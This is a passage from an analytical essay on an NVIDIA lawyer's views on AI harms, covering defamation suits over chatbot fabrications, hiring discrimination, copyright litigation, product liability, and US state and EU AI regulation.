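Her priorities could still be justified without that argument if fear of extinction takes attention away from people like Williams. Pope didn't quite say so, but others have. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

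The best evidence is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

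The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the headlines raised it by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily have been chance.

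This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't stop people from worrying about ordinary problems. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures. A voter can easily worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed people's opinions and did not measure how lawmakers, funders or companies spent their time.

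Given that gap, Pope's best reply is probably to drop the unplugging argument and point out that present harms have known victims and, in some cases, known remedies. A legislator who spent an hour on bringing Detroit's rules to other cities would quite likely prevent some wrongful arrests, while nobody can say with confidence what an hour spent on extinction risk would achieve.

Pope's argument gives too little weight to how much is at stake. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Even a much smaller chance would justify a lot of work, much of which would have to be done before such systems exist. The choice is also less stark than Pope makes it, because independent testing and people with the authority to stop a system would help against both current harms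 and the risk of extinction.

Pope has made no known public statement on extinction since 2024, and too little of her later talks survives to tell whether she has changed her mind.

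## Who answers for AI harms, and what law and companies should do

Pope looks first to existing laws to address harms from AI. She told Techopedia that AI is already subject to several kinds of law, including those that cover data privacy, defective products and intellectual property. She quoted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which warned businesses that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books."

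She is right that most of these laws apply. A ban on sex discrimination in hiring covers an employer whether its managers or its software reject women. But a law can apply to AI and still leave the victim without a remedy. Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or failed to check, and no person chooses the words when a chatbot generates a false accusation.

### The law professor and the chatbot

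The law professor in Pope's example of a false accusation is almost certainly Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. In 2023 another law professor, Eugene Volokh, asked ChatGPT for cases of sexual harassment at American law schools, and it invented one about Turley.

Pope said that if the professor sued, "a key question would be where the liability lies". She suggested it could lie with the company that deployed the chatbot or the person who typed the prompt, and did not choose between them. A third possibility is the developer that trained the model. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, so the distinction makes no difference there, but it matters a great deal to NVIDIA because other companies download and run its Nemotron models.

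The person who typed the prompt usually isn't liable. Defamation requires publication, which means communicating the statement to someone other than its victim, and Volokh only received it. Someone who repeats the chatbot's false statement as fact can be liable.

Someone suing a company has more to prove. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed what Delaware requires: the statement was defamatory, it reached a third party, it referred to the claimant, the third party understood that it was defamatory, and it caused injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Turley, a regular television commentator, would probably count as a public figure. A private person generally has to prove only carelessness.

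OpenAI won the first known decision in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled without a trial against Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters had sued after ChatGPT told a user that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The court found no defamatory meaning in the output, according to the law firm Benesch. The user had admitted that he didn't believe it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), and OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Those warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed that it was not negligent, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, calls these grounds "relatively conventional". Someone who lost a job because an employer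 believed a similar lie would have a much better case.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a better argument about what Google knew. He says he alerted the company in December 2023 that its chatbot was inventing things about him, and he wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. The 22 statements in his lawsuit, including invented accusations of rape, all came after those letters. In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. But Delaware's standard for complaints is low at this stage, and she didn't have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

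Some of Starbuck's evidence is what the chatbot told him about itself. He alleges that it admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and described a bias that Google had built in against people like him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams would not rule out, before the two sides exchange evidence, that the AI can review its own programming. Pope describes chatbots as models that predict a plausible reply. Such a model does not normally have access to other people's conversations, so the figure may well be another fabrication, and Google's logs would be much better evidence.

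Two more suits concern AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, says customers cancelled contracts, a kind of damage Walters lacked, after an Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. The company wants more than $100 million, and the case went back to a state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In Illinois, James Keene alleges that Google falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Google replied that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September the judge let part of the case proceed, and Keene has since added statements from this year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

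No US plaintiff had won such a case by November 2025, according to The Daily Record (2025), and the 2026 rulings against Google only allow claims to continue. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that a Munich court had gone further, treating AI Overviews as Google's own words and holding the company liable for false ones. In the US, the equivalent question involves Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh discusses why it does not protect AI-generated content.

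In these cases, OpenAI and Google ran the systems they had built. Suppose instead that a bank downloads NVIDIA's Nemotron model for its chatbot, which then falsely tells a customer that a local builder is a convicted fraudster. The bank delivered the statement and can correct its chatbot once the builder complains. NVIDIA never saw the statement and cannot access the bank's copy of the model, so the builder would struggle to show that NVIDIA was at fault. This version of Pope's question matters most to NVIDIA, her employer, and none of these cases is likely to settle it.

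### Hiring

Discrimination law fits AI better because a claimant doesn't always have to show what anyone knew or intended. Under US federal law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately screens out one group, unless the method is necessary for the job.

Pope's example is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool. Amazon's engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, though Pope dates the tool's end to 2018, when Reuters reported the story. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If so, the company caught its own mistake without a court's involvement.

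She also cited a 2023 study in which chatbots wrote recommendation letters that called men "thinkers" and associated women with "beauty" and "grace". She warned that companies using chatbots for such letters may break employment discrimination rules. That is possible, but a woman would have to find out how her letter differed from a man's and show that the difference harmed her.

Courts have begun to consider whether software suppliers, as well as employers, can be liable for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday, which sells screening software, as an agent of the employers that used it. In May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. Federal enforcement has moved the other way, with an executive order in April 2025 telling agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on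 unequal results without proof of intent. People can still sue privately, but they may never learn that software rejected them. To address this, Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

### Copyright and the suit against NVIDIA

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they trained models on its articles without permission and now compete with it. Pope described the claim to Techopedia as an example of existing law being applied, without saying who should win. According to the Authors Alliance, a writers' group, the case and related suits by authors and other publishers were still pending in November 2026.

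The main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Pope described it as letting people use "limited portions" of a work as a quotation or sample, which is too narrow for the argument about AI because developers copy whole books. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, though one judge warned that such copying will often be illegal. Pope is right that the EU has no general fair use doctrine, but it has an exception for text and data mining, which copyright owners can opt out of.

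NVIDIA is also a defendant in a lawsuit that three authors, led by the novelist Abdi Nazemian, filed in March 2024. They allege that it trained its NeMo models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. NVIDIA said it had complied with copyright law. How a company obtained the books may matter as much as whether it trained on them. Anthropic won a ruling that its training was fair use, but agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

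Pope doesn't mention the suit in either of her long 2024 interviews, and the report of her 2026 panel includes no comment from her on it. As NVIDIA's in-house counsel, she would hardly be free to discuss it. She advised other companies to obey each country's copyright law and to consider how even a perceived violation could damage their brand. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether a developer may train on a book.

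### Treating AI as a product

"At its core, AI is a product," Pope told Techopedia, and it should meet the safety requirements for any product in its category. A self-driving car, for example, has to satisfy the rules for cars and may need extra rules for detecting cyclists and pedestrians.

The word "product" also matters in court. Under product liability law, even a careful maker may have to pay for injuries from a defective product. The law firm Jones Walker reports that plaintiffs increasingly describe AI as a product for this reason, and that early rulings have let them proceed. California combined about a dozen ChatGPT suits into one proceeding in February 2026, and Florida's attorney general took action against OpenAI in June. Pope was talking about safety standards, not lawsuits, but these plaintiffs need courts to accept the same description. Product liability would do little for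 Turley, since it mostly covers injuries to people and property, not reputations.

Besides red-teaming and extra tests for riskier systems, Pope would like penetration tests before release, in which hired attackers try to break in, and benchmarks for comparing systems. She also suggested a certification framework to show customers that an AI system has met minimum standards.

European law is closer to her proposals than the new American state laws are. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

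| What Pope wants | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product safety rules | AI in products such as medical devices must also meet the rules for those products | Not covered |
| More testing where risk is higher | Stricter duties for uses such as recruitment and medical devices; few for a typical film recommender | Duties depend mainly on the size of the developer and its models |
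| Benchmarks | Developers of high-risk systems must state their accuracy, but there is no general pass mark | No common benchmark; developers describe their own assessments |
| Security tests and red-teaming | Adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models; cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
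| Certification | A conformity assessment before sale, which the developer often carries out itself | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The three state laws don't fit Pope's film and medical examples well. Legislators aimed them at the largest developers and at catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so a small company could sell a dangerous medical recommender and fall outside all three. Such catastrophes are much closer to the danger Pope dismisses than to the harms she wants regulators to address. The laws do carry penalties, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

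The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In March the European Parliament voted to delay parts of the Act, but member governments also had to approve the delay. At GTC that month, Pope said the main change over the next year would be a shift from making policy to enforcing it, but that it was unclear what the EU would enforce. She did not expect federal rules in the United States soon, according to *AI regulations are already out of date*. Her fellow panellist William Dunning thought current laws did not cover AI agents, which act with little supervision, or models that update themselves.

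Certification is the hardest of her proposals to carry out, because a single language model can recommend both films and surgery. People would learn little about either use from a certificate for the model alone. It would make more sense to certify the finished medical system, including its data and guardrails, and to check it again whenever the developer changes the model. Pope didn't say who should issue certificates or whether a system without one should stay off the market.

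Her premise also leaves some harms without a remedy. An invented accusation may damage a public figure who can't prove that anyone knew it was false. No general law requires a chatbot to work in Swahili, although Pope counts exclusion from AI among the threats to communities. Even when a law applies, it may be unclear how. At a 2025 conference, Guido Scorza of Italy's data protection authority said that regulators' most important responsibility was to give industry legal certainty, and admitted that they probably still couldn't always do so, according to IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025).

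### Who pays under a contract

Companies can settle some of these questions between themselves, which is why the March 2024 GTC panel on generative AI discussed indemnification, a supplier's promise to cover a customer's losses. The customer's protection depends on the promise's exceptions and the supplier's ability to pay.

Free models usually come without legal protection for the businesses that use them. The day before the panel, Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok-1 model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims warranties and most liability. A business that builds on such a model can inspect and change it, but will probably bear its own losses. Futurum Group's Bob Sutor also asked whether open models are more secure and what happens when criminals get them. He wanted developers to learn about ethics and law as part of their job, as they had with security.

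NVIDIA's page for the recording, *Beyond the Output* (2024), lists two more topics, the removal of toxic content and where human review is most effective, but doesn't identify who argued what. The panel suggested that developers give legislators technical options. This is good advice because developers know which safeguards are practical. But they also have an interest in recommending the cheap ones, so legislators need independent engineers to check their recommendations.

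### When companies govern themselves

Pope puts much of the duty to prevent harm on companies. She told Tech'ed Up that it was "incumbent upon us in the industry" to stop voice-cloning scams and similar abuses while letting good uses continue. This view is compatible with regulation. A law against fraud punishes scammers after the fact, if the police can find them, while the company that supplies the voice software can act beforehand.

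In September 2023 NVIDIA joined the White House voluntary commitments, under which AI companies agreed to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limits publicly. NVIDIA still says its work is "in line with" them. In 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Assessment, which rates a model's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. This approach is close to Pope's idea of matching tests to risk. The dangers the assessment covers include large-scale discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons. NVIDIA's staff must also follow the company's *Our Code* and can report violations anonymously, but NVIDIA decides on any discipline.

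NVIDIA has opposed some outside rules. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against laws that would require remote "kill switches" in its chips, saying hackers could exploit them. In December 2025 Jensen Huang said that separate AI rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt, and he called for a federal standard. NVIDIA tightened its own oversight in 2026 by expanding its export control programmes, though the government already sets binding rules in that area. Pope hasn't said in her known interviews whether she shares the company's positions.

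There is a good case for letting companies do much of this work. They know their systems better than a regulator does, can act before anyone is harmed, and can refuse a use that is legal but cruel. Legislators are also slow. The laws Dunning discussed were only a few years old, and he thought they already failed to cover AI agents.

A safeguard is harder to keep when it costs money, because a company that refuses a profitable use may lose the customer to a competitor. The people who would be harmed have no vote on the company's decision, and the company can weaken its own rules whenever it likes. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers with a false promise, but a phrase such as "in line with" is so vague that it would be hard to show NVIDIA had broken a promise that uses it.

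California partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and those that don't follow them can be fined. Illinois will add the independent audits, which Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls a first for a state. NVIDIA meets the California law's revenue threshold, but selling chips to frontier developers does not make it a frontier developer under that law.

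Pope's comparison with cars helps show what AI oversight still lacks. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, much as she would have AI companies test their own models. But carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and a federal agency can test the cars and order a recall. AI companies in the United States have no equivalent regulator.
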